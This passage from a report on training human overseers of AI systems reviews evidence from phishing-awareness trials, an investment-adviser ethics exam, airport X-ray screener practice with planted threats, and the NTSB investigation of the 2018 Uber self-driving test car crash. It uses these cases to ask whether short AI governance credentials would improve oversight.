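| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Training made almost no difference to how many people fell for the most effective phishing email. Over the eight months, 56% of all staff clicked on at least one phishing email.

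The 1.7 points are an average over everyone in the trained groups, including people who had not yet clicked and so had never seen a lesson. The effect on people who did see one was probably larger, but an employer who buys such a programme gets the average. Ho and colleagues counted only clicks on phishing emails, not whether trained staff also ignored more genuine ones, so some of the gain may come from greater suspicion of all email.

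Most people hardly looked at the lessons. Depending on the type of lesson, between 37% and 51% of sessions were recorded as lasting zero seconds, although browser settings that block the timer may account for some of these. More than three-quarters of sessions lasted less than a minute, and staff completed only 24% of all sessions.

The most encouraging result is that people who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who received one and abandoned it. But people chose whether to finish, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because people who finished a static lesson did no better than people who abandoned one. Their argument is weaker than it looks, because finishing a static lesson meant pressing a button at the bottom of a page, while finishing an interactive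 one meant answering every question, which probably selected more careful people.

Comparing whole groups avoids this problem because the researchers assigned people to them at random. The interactive and static groups both clicked on about 12% of emails. So few people finished the lessons that this average could hide a real benefit from the interactive ones, but the trial does not show one.

### The annual course and how fast training fades

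The yearly course was a separate, compulsory online module. According to Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short*, it took 35 to 40 minutes and included videos and quizzes. Employees' years began on different dates, so Ho and colleagues could compare people who had just finished the course with those who had finished it many months earlier. Recent completion did not predict who would click. For every additional 30 days since the course, the odds of clicking changed by a factor of 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.996 to 1.000), so if anything, people who had taken the course longer ago clicked slightly less.

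Everyone had to take the course, so there was no untrained group, and in principle the course could have given all staff a permanent benefit. Earlier research makes that unlikely. In the studies that Ho and colleagues review, people scored better on security quizzes straight after training but were back at their old level four to five months later, and in one study after a month. If the course's benefit had faded like this, recent finishers would have clicked less often than people who had finished earlier. Most likely, the course had little effect on clicking.

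The decay of phishing knowledge also raises a concern about AI credentials such as the AIGP, which holders can renew without another exam. If knowledge of AI failures fades as quickly, someone hired 18 months after the exam may have forgotten most of it.

### When training made things worse

The San Diego trial followed a Zurich study with a more surprising result. Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, worked with a company in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. Over 15 months, it sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. Employees in a randomly chosen half who fell for an email saw a training page with an explanation, tips, a video and quizzes, but they did not have to read it.

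The trained half clicked 3,593 times and the untrained half 3,087 times. Trained staff also took further steps, such as entering a password, 27% more often. The researchers later sent a questionnaire to 1,000 employees, and 151 completed it. Of those who remembered the training page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. This sense of safety is a plausible explanation for the result, but there were too few responses to establish it. It would be worth checking whether certificates in AI oversight could have the same effect.

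Two other measures in the Zurich experiment worked much better. The researchers randomly assigned some staff to see a warning above the simulated emails that the message looked suspicious. Staff without warnings clicked 3,964 times, while an equally large group with a short warning clicked 1,427 times. A longer warning that listed the reasons for suspicion did about as well as the short one. These warnings resemble the traffic light that helped the Lahore doctors, because they show people which item deserves attention. However, the experiment favoured the warnings by placing them only on simulated phishing emails. They were therefore always right, and staff may have come to recognise them as the sign of a test.

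The company also added a button for reporting suspicious emails. About a tenth of the reports on simulated emails arrived within five minutes, and staff kept reporting throughout the 15 months. Lain and colleagues estimate that in the last five months the reports would have exposed 252 real phishing campaigns, with the IT department checking one or two emails a day by hand. Reporting can work without every employee being competent, because a few alert people can protect everyone else if somebody acts on their reports.

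A later study by members of the same group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), was less negative about training. The researchers sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a partner company. This time, people who received training after a mistake did improve. But a message that only warned of consequences for further mistakes worked at least as well, so the researchers concluded that the benefit came from the reminder, not the content. Employees rarely read the material, and even those who fell for phishing most often felt it told them nothing new. Their mistakes came from inattention more than from not knowing the signs of phishing.

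### Making people take the course

These lessons may have failed because people could close the page. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested compulsory training at a US financial technology company. They randomly assigned employees to a lecture and quiz, a lecture and quiz followed by practice on example emails, or no training until after the study. Within three months, each of the 12,511 employees who completed the study received one simulated phishing email.

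Among trained staff, 10.5% clicked on a phishing email, compared with 9.8% of untrained staff. Training did not reliably increase reporting either (9.7% against 8.9%), and the practice exercises had no measurable additional effect. The difficulty of the email mattered far more, with click rates of 7.0% for emails that were easy to spot and 15.0% for hard ones. The company's security staff had rated difficulty on a scale from the US standards agency NIST, based on how many clues each email contained and how well it fitted the recipients' normal work.

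This trial resembles a short credential more closely than the San Diego lessons do, because everyone in the trained groups had to finish a course before the test. Its weakness is that the control group had only 462 people, since the company had to train nearly all its staff that year for compliance reasons. Chance could easily shift the click rate in a group that small by two or three points, so the trial could have missed a real benefit as large as the one in San Diego.

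Rozema and Davis also leave open whether training helps more with hard phishing emails than with easy ones. They report no difference by difficulty, but the p-value they give for clicks, 0.014, would normally count as evidence of one. On their figures, the comparison between trained and untrained staff was nine or ten points more favourable to training on hard emails than on easy ones. That would be a valuable exception if it held up, but it rests on fewer than 200 untrained people who received a hard email. Somebody would have to repeat the experiment with a larger control group to test it.

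Other evidence on mandatory training is no more encouraging. Lain and colleagues found in 2024 that forcing the most susceptible employees to complete training did not significantly help them. Ho and colleagues describe a US healthcare study in which people who had failed five or more phishing simulations had to take an intensive offline course. They kept failing more often than their coworkers, but the study had no untrained group of equally susceptible people, so it is unclear whether the course helped.

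### The evidence that training works

Laboratory studies report much better results from phishing training. Ho and colleagues cite many in which volunteers became better at telling phishing emails from genuine ones, and some in which practice and immediate feedback helped. These volunteers often spent several minutes on the material (15 in one study), while most employees in San Diego spent less than one. So the laboratory results may hold for people who pay attention to the lesson.

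*Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 69 studies of security training. It measured effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 1 would lift an average person above about 84% of the untrained. Training improved knowledge and attitudes by 1.02 and behaviour by 0.36. The interval for behaviour ran from −0.09 to 0.80, so the data are compatible with no effect and with a large one.

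Prümmer and colleagues describe this as "a clear inability of current training approaches to change behaviour", which is stronger than their interval allows. But the gap between knowledge and behaviour matters to anyone who judges a course by its exam. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *the way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, 48 of the studies measured outcomes such as knowledge, attitudes and intentions, while 33 measured behaviour, some of them through self-reports. Much of the newer work has the same limit. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) describes a pilot in which customised interactive lessons raised quiz accuracy by 20 to 25%, but the participants came from a university and nobody tested them later.

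The best field evidence of a gain comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), which followed just over 1,300 employees of 20 companies in Europe through 2024. Employees who fell for a simulated phishing email had to complete a short module before going back to work. The share of simulated emails that succeeded fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

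Halving the failure rate would be useful, but the study had no untrained group to show whether the training caused it. Its 31 types of email had success rates from 0% to 36%, so using slightly more recognisable emails in the autumn could have produced part of the decline. Tóth and colleagues also say that people who failed once and received training were 70% less likely to fail again. But their figures show that about two-thirds of those who failed once never failed again, and about two-thirds of all employees never failed at all, so this is no evidence that the module worked.

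The companies also had something close to a short credential. New employees had to take an online course and get at least eight out of ten multiple-choice questions right before they received access to internal systems, and they had to requalify every year. Yet in the periods when many people joined, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce and about 25% of the successful attacks. They had presumably just passed the test. A newcomer does not yet know what a normal message from the personnel department looks like, and ten questions on phishing do not teach that. (An AI overseer who has just joined a credit department may have the same difficulty with its model's outputs.)

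Companies that sell training report larger gains. *Security awareness training can curb phishing* (Davison, 2026) cites a claim by KnowBe4 that African organisations can reduce their susceptibility to phishing by 79% in a year. The claim is based on 42 million simulated emails, but KnowBe4 sells the training and also supplied the annual course at San Diego. If the figure is a fall over time among its customers, it has the same weakness as the European result, even with that many emails.

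Small trials have added little. For *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues showed some staff at a Norwegian hospital a message about the conflict between knowing the risks and clicking anyway. Of the 32 who saw it, 14 then clicked on a simulated phishing email, compared with 22 of the 34 who had not, but the study's main test found no reliable difference.

The design of the lesson may matter more than its length. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns that a university ran between 2016 and 2020. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson. Even so, clicking on one email made people between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next, after adjusting for some people always being more prone to click. The increase was greatest when the next email used the same persuasive tricks, which is where a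 lesson should have helped most.

The increase almost disappeared when the lesson dealt with the emotions or mental shortcuts that the email had exploited and urged people to report such messages. This is promising for course designers, but the university did not assign lessons at random and used these lessons mostly in later campaigns, so the emails or the passage of time might explain the result. Everyone who clicked saw some lesson, so the study also cannot separate the effect of a bad lesson from the effect of clicking.

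Clicks may not be the best measure of whether phishing training works. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) reports an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that recommends also tracking leaked passwords and reports to the security team. A course that left clicks unchanged but made people report their mistakes sooner would still be useful, and the San Diego trial could not have detected that effect.

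### How an AI overseer's job differs

In some ways, training looks more promising for an AI overseer than for an employee with a full inbox. Checking outputs is the overseer's job, so they have a reason to study, and a sensible employer gives them time to check. San Diego's staff probably closed the lessons because security distracted them from their work, whereas the Lahore doctors took 20 hours of AI training. But lack of interest can't fully explain the poor results of phishing training, because the compulsory courses in San Diego and at the financial company had no detectable benefit either.

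Small gains also matter more in oversight than in phishing defense. A phisher often needs only one victim. If 20 people receive an email and each has a 14% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is about 95%. Reducing each person's chance to 12% only lowers that to 92%. Wrong AI outputs mostly cause harm individually, so an overseer who accepts 12% of them instead of 14% prevents about a seventh of the harm that would otherwise get through, which could easily justify a short course.

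An AI system's errors are probably harder to spot than phishing emails. A phishing email comes from an outsider and often contains a clue, such as an odd address or a link to the wrong site. The system's wrong outputs come from the same source as its right ones, in the same fluent style. They most resemble the hard emails at the financial company, which contained few clues and fitted the recipients' work. An employee who doubts an email can also phone the supposed sender, but a clerk who doubts a credit score may have no quick way to check it.

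People who receive mostly genuine emails can become complacent, as can people who oversee a reliable AI system. But San Diego's staff received a test email about once a month, while an overseer might wait much longer for a serious error. If phishing is mainly a problem of attention, as Lain and colleagues concluded, regularly planting errors for overseers to find may help them more than another lesson on how AI fails. The planted errors would remind overseers to check and show the employer who was still doing so.

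The benefit of reporting carries over only partly from phishing to AI oversight. If a hundred nurses use the same model and it keeps making the same mistake, one nurse who reports it can protect the other 99 and their patients. But when a model misreads a single scan, usually only one person is looking at it, so there is no colleague to catch and report the error.

*How effective are social engineering interventions?*, another meta-analysis, found that interventions worked better when they were more intensive and when they were more narrowly focused. A short certificate covering all of AI governance is broad and can't be very intensive on any one topic. Practice on the typical mistakes of the system an overseer uses would be narrower, but the employer would have to build it and update it whenever the system changed.

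Employers who must train everybody can still run a randomised test of their course by drawing lots to decide who takes it now and who takes it three months later. The financial company did much the same with phishing emails, but put too few people in the later group.

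## Investment advisers and airport screeners: two short qualifications with measured results

Most phishing courses did little to change people's behavior at work. Two short qualifications in other fields have better results: the exam that Americans take before they sell investment advice, and the certification and training of airport screeners who search X-ray images of bags. Both fields keep unusually good records of what qualified people go on to do.

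### Thirty fewer questions on ethics

In the United States, financial representatives must pass further exams before they can sell investment advice, so the qualification is a licence. One of these exams, the Series 66, covers technical material, such as financial ratios and types of investment. It also covers rules on matters like record-keeping and when an adviser may hold a client's money, and the ethical duty to put the client's interests first.

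Until the end of 2009, rules and ethics made up 80% of the Series 66 exam. On 1 January 2010, after calls for more technical training, the exam's designers cut that share to 50%. The outline in NASAA's *Uniform Combined State Law Examination (Series 66)* (2011) divides 100 questions among the topics, so about 30 questions moved from rules and ethics to other topics.

Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, used the change to test whether an exam's content affects conduct. They had records on nearly 1.2 million advisers and representatives from 2007 to 2017 (MIT Sloan, *Can ethics be taught?*, 2019). They took misconduct largely from BrokerCheck, a database of customer complaints, regulatory actions, dismissals and court proceedings (Ethics Unwrapped, *Can Ethics Be Taught?*). They compared advisers who had the same employer, location and year but had passed different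 versions of the exam. Those who had passed the older version, which covered more ethics, were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct.

Matching advisers in this way matters because an aggressive branch manager or a market crash can lead to complaints against everyone in an office, whichever exam they took. A quarter is a large effect for about 30 questions. But *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least* (Sutherland, 2020) reports that only about one in 12 people in these jobs has any misconduct on record. Most advisers would therefore have behaved well after either exam.

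### Why the older exam might have worked

Kowaleski and colleagues tested whether advisers who had passed the older exam broke fewer rules by accident because they knew more of them. They looked separately at 18,754 incidents of fraud, theft and deceit, which everyone knows to be wrong. Advisers who had passed the older exam committed fewer of these too, and the researchers concluded that the exam had changed what advisers regarded as acceptable.

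The older exam might instead have kept dishonest people out. Kowaleski and colleagues, who compared advisers with similar qualifications and experience, argue that selection does not explain the result. Their argument is supported by the fact that the least experienced advisers responded most to the ethics content, while those with several years in the industry responded little or not at all. If the exam had screened out dishonest people, it should have done so among veterans as well as beginners. It is also hard to see how multiple-choice questions could screen out dishonest candidates, who can learn the expected answers like anybody else.

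Sutherland attributes the results to a "priming" effect of the exam, in which early exposure to rules and ethics prepares people to behave well later. The results fit this explanation, but the study did not observe what people were thinking.

The comparison is still not randomised, because everyone who passed the older exam qualified before 2010 and everyone who passed the newer one qualified later, with the financial crisis in between. Adjusting for experience removes only part of that difference. Admission standards were also changing. On the day the Series 66 changed, the pass mark for the related Series 65 exam rose from 68.5% to 72%, according to RIA Compliance Consultants' *Recent Changes Regarding the Series 65 and Series 66 Examinations* (2010).

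BrokerCheck also includes only reported misconduct. If advisers who had studied the rules more closely were better at hiding misconduct, some of the improvement would not be real. Hiding seems unlikely to explain most of the improvement, but the data are not enough to rule that out.

### What the adviser study can tell us about overseers

The study compares two versions of an exam, so it can't show whether either is better than no exam. It also doesn't show whether the older version was better overall. Sutherland points out that advisers who faced more technical questions may have given their clients better recommendations, which the study did not assess.

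The study also measured conduct, whereas an overseer has to notice errors. An adviser tempted to take a client's money knows what is happening and has time to think about it, but a clerk who approves a wrong credit score usually does not know there is anything to decide. The result is therefore better evidence about the part of oversight that depends on integrity, such as refusing to approve a system that everyone else wants to launch.

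One finding comes closer to oversight. When the scandal over millions of fake accounts at Wells Fargo broke in 2016, the bank's advisers who had passed the older exam were the most likely to leave. Across firms, advisers with more ethics training were 6.5% more likely to leave employers that were heading for a major scandal, according to Walsh's *Can ethics be taught?*. These advisers seem to have noticed a problem before the public did, but they responded by resigning, which does not stop the misconduct.

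The benefit also depended on the workplace. The exam's content often had no effect on advisers in firms where misconduct was common. The same was true of advisers who had already committed misconduct, who are about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct in future. So the exam had the least effect on the people and firms that most needed to improve. An ethics module probably won't get staff to speak up if their organisation punishes them for delaying a product launch.

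Kowaleski said it was surprising to find any effect, because business people often do not recognise that they are making an ethical decision (quoted in Roddel (2019), *Can ethics be taught?*). The management writer Peter Drucker had dismissed business ethics courses as existing "largely for the sake of appearances". This exam probably did more than the phishing lessons partly because candidates had to pass it to get the job they wanted, which gave them a strong reason to study. Most of the hospital staff in San Diego closed the phishing lesson within a minute.

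### How airport screeners qualify

A screener looks at an X-ray image for a few seconds and decides whether the bag can go through or needs a further search. Guns and bombs are extremely rare, and harmless objects can hide them. Many machines now mark possible explosives automatically. The job is close to that of an operator who checks AI outputs one at a time.

Screeners must be certified before they work and recertified periodically, according to CASRA, a research centre in Zurich. In the EU, national authorities set the standards for selecting, training and certifying screeners, and those standards must comply with EU regulations. Britain introduced a national test in 2003. QinetiQ's *National X-Ray Competency Test* says it was meant to certify competence and encourage better selection and training. The test now has versions for cabin bags, hold bags, and cargo and mail.

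After the exam, EU rules require additional training for any screener whose measured detection at work falls below a threshold. They also limit screeners to 20 minutes of viewing images at a time, followed by a ten-minute break or another task at the checkpoint (Buser, 2023, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*).

Adrian Schwaninger, a psychologist at a Swiss university of applied sciences, and his colleagues measure screeners' skill with the X-Ray Competency Assessment Test. It contains 256 images, half of which include a gun, a knife, a home-made bomb or another prohibited item. Half of these items appear at an awkward angle. Screeners have 10 to 15 seconds to judge each bag, and the test counts both the threats they catch and the harmless bags they reject. None of the AI governance exams described above asks candidates to do a comparable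 task.

### Twenty minutes of practice a week

Schwaninger's group also developed X-Ray Tutor, a program for practising the same task. It combines pictures of real bags with pictures of threats from a library of hundreds of objects, many photographed from up to 72 angles. After each answer, trainees learn whether they were right and can see any object they missed. The program begins with easy views and gradually adds rotation and clutter, at a pace that depends on each trainee's results. Trainees see 150 to 300 images in a 20-minute session.

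Michel, de Ruiter and colleagues followed 97 screeners at a European airport through about eight months of weekly practice (*Computer-Based Training Increases Efficiency in X-Ray Image Interpretation by Aviation Security Screeners*). Detection scores (d') improved, and test date accounted for 36% of the variation in scores on easy views and 46% on difficult ones. By convention, 14% is a large effect. The biggest gains were on home-made bombs, which screeners almost never see at work. Screeners also spotted threats faster. The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking the same test three times.

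Two experiments at other European airports compared screeners who used X-Ray Tutor for about 20 minutes a week with screeners who were supposed to spend the same time on a conventional program. The conventional program had a smaller image library and did not adapt to the individual. The table gives effects in standard deviations after three months, unless noted.

| | Airport 1 | Airport 2 |
|---|---|---|
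| Screeners using X-Ray Tutor | 97 | 84 |
| Screeners using a conventional program | 112 | 79 |
| Lead of the X-Ray Tutor group | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| X-Ray Tutor group's gain on objects it had practised | 1.19 | 1.77 |
| X-Ray Tutor group's gain on similar objects it had not practised | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| Conventional group's gain | None, even after six months | 0.24 to 0.32 |

These are very large effects for little more than four hours of practice. An average X-Ray Tutor user would have outscored about 85% of the comparison group. Airports around the world use the conventional programs, yet one of them produced no improvement in six months. A regulator who checked only training hours would have treated the two programs as equivalent.

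There are good reasons to discount the size of the gap. CASRA, with which Schwaninger is affiliated, also supplies X-Ray Tutor, and its *News & Newsletter* reports that it won a contract to train Chilean customs staff. The test was built into X-Ray Tutor and looked like the training, which gave X-Ray Tutor users an advantage. The researchers had logs of how long those users practised but had to rely on the security companies' reports for the comparison groups. The detection rates are secret for security reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether a large gain took screeners from terrible to mediocre or from good to excellent.

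A larger study had similar results. Over four years, 5,717 screeners took the test annually and practised with X-Ray Tutor for varying amounts of time. Detection improved strongly with practice for all four kinds of threat. People who practise more may be more conscientious, but the researchers partly controlled for this by also tracking the same screeners over time. *Adaptive computer-based training increases on the job performance of x-ray screeners* (Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter, 2007) reports gains at work as well.

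The gains do not look like mere suspicion. Michel and colleagues found that scores rose mainly because screeners caught more threats. In X-ray screening, d' can mislead, because the images with a threat vary more in how suspicious they look than the images without one. Buser recommends a modified measure:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

For X-ray images, s is about 0.6. If it were 1, the formula would reduce to d'. With an s of 0.6, if a screener's ability to detect threats stays the same, d' falls as the screener becomes more suspicious and rises as the screener becomes more lenient. Greater leniency would have reduced the number of threats caught, so it can't explain Michel and colleagues' result.

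### Whether the practice transfers

Half of the threats in the test were not in X-Ray Tutor's library, but each closely resembled one that was. Practice helped with these too, whereas the Berlin students did less well with a kind of failure they had not practised. The exception was knives at one of the two airports, where practice with some knives had not reliably improved detection of others after three months. Knives have few distinctive features and can look like a pen from some angles.

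It is unclear how far this transfer extends. In an experiment by Smith and colleagues, detection fell sharply when new images from the same categories replaced the objects people had practised on. Schwaninger's group acknowledges that trainees may have recognised its untrained objects because they resembled the trained ones. The cautious reading is that practice on one pistol helps with a similar pistol. By analogy, an overseer who has practised on invented court cases may well spot an invented medical paper, but these results give no reason to expect that the practice would help them notice a missing fact.

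Another analysis by the group divided the time screeners spent on each bag into searching the image and everything else, such as recognising an object and deciding what to do. The results suggest that training mostly improves the second part. That may be relevant to the Berlin students who opened every reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis, because they too failed to recognise what was in front of them.

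CASRA says that some people lack the visual abilities to become good screeners, and it sells tests for use before hiring. Good results from certified screeners therefore reflect both selection and training.

### False threats in real bags

At many airports, the X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the machine immediately shows whether the threat was artificial, and the screener then checks the bag again without the added image. The system records every hit and miss. According to *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, the idea is older than airport screening, and in 1964 the psychologist Broadbent was discussing "artificial signals interspersed amongst the real ones" for radar monitors and factory inspectors.

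Airports typically add a threat to 1% to 4% of bags. This measures detection and also makes threats less rare. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, so a screener who expects to see a gun today is more likely to notice a real one. The planted threats therefore improve the performance they measure, so they can't show how well screeners would do without them.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined whether the scores can be trusted, using four years of data from one European airport that covered 1.2 million planted threats and 728 screeners. To measure reliability, they split each screener's results in two and checked whether the halves agreed. A reliability of 0 means the halves agree only by chance, and 1 means they are perfectly consistent. They recommend at least 0.7 if the score is used as a rough indication,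 and at least 0.8 if it has consequences for the screener.

About 100 planted threats per screener were enough for 0.7. A longer test is more reliable, as described by the Spearman–Brown formula:

r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. By this formula, a reliability of 0.8 requires about 170 planted threats, and 0.9 requires nearly 390. The average screener at this airport saw 345 in six months.

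The test also became less informative over time. In the first half-year, 92 planted threats were enough for a reliability of 0.7, but by the eighth, 205 were needed. Screeners were catching more of them, so there was less difference between strong and weak performers. Some of the increase may have been real improvement. But each type of machine had only about 1,000 threat images, of which the airport replaced at least 10% each year, so screeners may have come to recognize the images. In another study, screeners considered about a third of such images unrealistic, so some may have learned to notice signs that an image was fake instead of detecting the threat itself.

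### What screeners missed in covert tests

Buser and colleagues tested whether the scores reflected real detection by comparing them with the results of covert tests, in which hired testers tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more planted images were also more likely to catch the smuggled items. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues had found a modest correlation (0.31) in one dataset and none in another, so this larger study is the best evidence so far that scores on planted images reflect screeners' ability to detect real threats.

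In the covert tests, screeners caught an average of 79.5% of the smuggled items, so about one in five got past people who had passed a practical exam, trained regularly and knew that the machine was testing them. The tests covered only one airport and included no untrained screeners for comparison. Still, an employer should not expect a weaker credential to make overseers near-perfect.

Covert tests alone would be a poor way to assess individual screeners. Screeners in the analysis averaged only about 2.5 covert tests over four years, too few to tell a weak screener from an unlucky one. Planted images provide hundreds of measurements, and occasional covert tests show whether those measurements can be trusted.

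Airports can also use planted threats to test work rules such as the 20-minute limit, which probably comes from laboratory research on other kinds of monitoring. Buser had 22 screeners at an international airport work for up to an hour in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. Their detection rate fell over time only when they were working through images quickly. The length of the session, the pace and other measured conditions explained 1.8% of the variation in whether a screener caught a planted threat, while differences between screeners explained 9.9%.

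### When the machine raises the alarm

Many newer machines also highlight areas that may contain explosives. In some countries, according to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2019), screeners decide whether the highlighted area is harmless. In others, every bag with a highlighted area automatically goes to a further search.

Whether screeners take alarms seriously depends on how often the alarms are right. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021) calls the probability that there is a threat when the machine raises an alarm the positive predictive value. Several studies have found that people comply with alarms more often when this value is higher.

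When threats are rare, only a small share of alarms will be right. Suppose a machine detects 90% of explosives and wrongly marks 10% of harmless bags. If one bag in 100 contained explosives, about one alarm in 12 would be right. If one bag in a million did, about one alarm in 110,000 would be. A screener who ignored every alarm would almost always be correct but would miss the bag with explosives. The sepsis model that US hospitals adopted had a milder version of this problem, since about 88% of its alerts were false.

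Sending every marked bag to a further search removes the temptation to dismiss alarms, but it leads to many needless searches and doesn't catch threats the machine fails to mark. Training screeners can't change how often alarms are right either, although planting realistic explosives would raise that rate, provided the machine marked them as it would real ones.

### Planting errors in an AI overseer's work

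An employer could copy threat image projection by inserting known errors among an AI system's real outputs and recording whether the overseer catches them. The airport results suggest several requirements:

- The errors should look real. Mistakes that the system has actually made are better than errors written for the test, which overseers may recognise by their style.
- The software must intercept a planted error if the overseer approves it, so that no patient gets the wrong dose and no applicant a false refusal.
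- Somebody must check a sample of the rejected outputs. Threat images added to passengers' bags measure only hits, and an overseer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.
- The employer must keep adding new errors, especially after an update to the system.

An overseer who reviews 50 outputs a day, 3% of them planted errors, would need only about 67 working days to meet 100 planted errors. If the overseer caught 80% of them, the standard error would be about 4 percentage points, compared with about 9 for a test with 20 errors. An employer who needed 170 errors for a judgement that could get someone dismissed would have to wait more than five months. The totals of 100 and 170 assume that overseers differ from one another about as much as the airport's screeners do.

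Airport screeners are easier to test than the people who oversee many AI systems. A bag either contains a gun or it doesn't, so anyone can build a library of images with known answers. Doctors could build a similar library from scans for which a later biopsy settled the diagnosis. When a model ranks job applicants, nobody may know which rankings were wrong, and an employer could plant only crude errors, such as a candidate with no relevant experience at the top of the list. Planted errors also test only for failures that somebody has already thought of.

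### What the AI credentials have in common with these two

| | Adviser exam | Screener certification | AIGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required by law for the work | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the exam tests | Knowledge of finance, rules and ethics | Spotting threats in images | Knowledge of AI, law and governance |
| Practice on known answers after qualifying | Not part of the exam | Weekly, at the airports studied | None required |
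| Record of later performance | Public database of misconduct | Planted threats and covert tests | None published |
| Measured result | A quarter less misconduct with more ethics content | Large gains in detection from good training | No public study |

The AIGP most resembles the adviser exam. Both use written questions on rules and good practice, and the AIGP also comes with a code of conduct. It is reasonable to hope that studying AI risks early in a career makes some people more willing to object to a careless deployment. But advisers had to pass their exam before they could do the work. AIGP candidates face no such requirement, so they do not have the same incentive. No public record links harmful AI deployments to the people responsible, so researchers could not repeat the adviser study even if the IAPP changed its exam.

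None of the AI credentials on sale has the features that improved screeners' detection. Twenty minutes a week is only about 17 hours a year, and ISACA already asks holders of its AI audit certification for ten hours of education on AI, so time is not the obstacle. An issuer could spend those hours on practice with real AI outputs, some right and some wrong, and tell holders after each one whether they had judged it correctly. The issuer could also use the results to show whether holders were improving. The practice would have to differ by occupation, because a radiologist and a loan officer need different examples, which would make it much more expensive to produce than a single exam for everybody.

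## Trained overseers in poor conditions: a test car and AI agents

Airport screeners work in short shifts, practise every week and get immediate feedback on planted threats. Vehicle operators at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was developing a self-driving car, had solid training but little support afterwards. On 18 March 2018, one of the group's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat had a television show streaming on her phone. The fullest account of the crash is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

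### Three weeks of training and a phone

The training lasted at least three weeks, while the IAPP recommends 30 hours of study for its AI governance exam. Trainees began with company policy, which included a ban on phones, and learned to handle the car. In the second week they drove on a closed course with motorised dummies as pedestrians, some crossing where there was no crosswalk. They also learned the automated system's limits and had to keep their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Those who passed a written test and a driving test spent another week with a mentor. The operator in Tempe had done all this, attended refresher classes and completed the test route 73 times with the system in control.

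When she started, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 the company gave both jobs to one person per car. A new tablet had made the logging easier, and using one person per car allowed the company to run more cars.

On the night of the crash, the operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone. One of these glances lasted 26.5 seconds. The table shows the last six seconds.

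| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds off braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
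| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's trainers drilled operators on that situation. The one-second delay, meant to prevent needless hard braking after false alarms, left the operator to handle the emergency without alerting her to it.

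The car came with Volvo's emergency braking system, but Uber's engineers set it to switch off during automated driving, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's. In Volvo's simulations, the system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

### What a better course could have changed

The NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge of the system as a factor. It calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

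The operator could also respond to an alert. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds. The alert for the crash itself came a fifth of a second before impact. So she had the knowledge and skill but failed in performance, which her written and driving tests could not have predicted.

A better course might have helped a little. According to the NTSB, the company had not adequately recognised the risk of automation complacency, so its training may have barely covered it. But the operator made an omission error, and Skitka's briefing on automation bias did not reduce those errors. The investigators doubted people's ability to monitor automation for failures, writing that "humans are very poor at this task".

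The company's management decisions also contributed to the crash, and no operator's course could have fixed them. A second person in the car would also have watched the road and made it harder for the operator to stream a television show. A camera inside the car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even these infrequent checks identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, so the Tempe operator was not the only one to break it. The company retrained nine of the 18 and dismissed the other nine.

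Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of the test car's operator before the crash. She had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. None of these criteria required anyone to check whether she watched the road.

The operator was still at fault because she broke a clear rule, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. But it also listed the company's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

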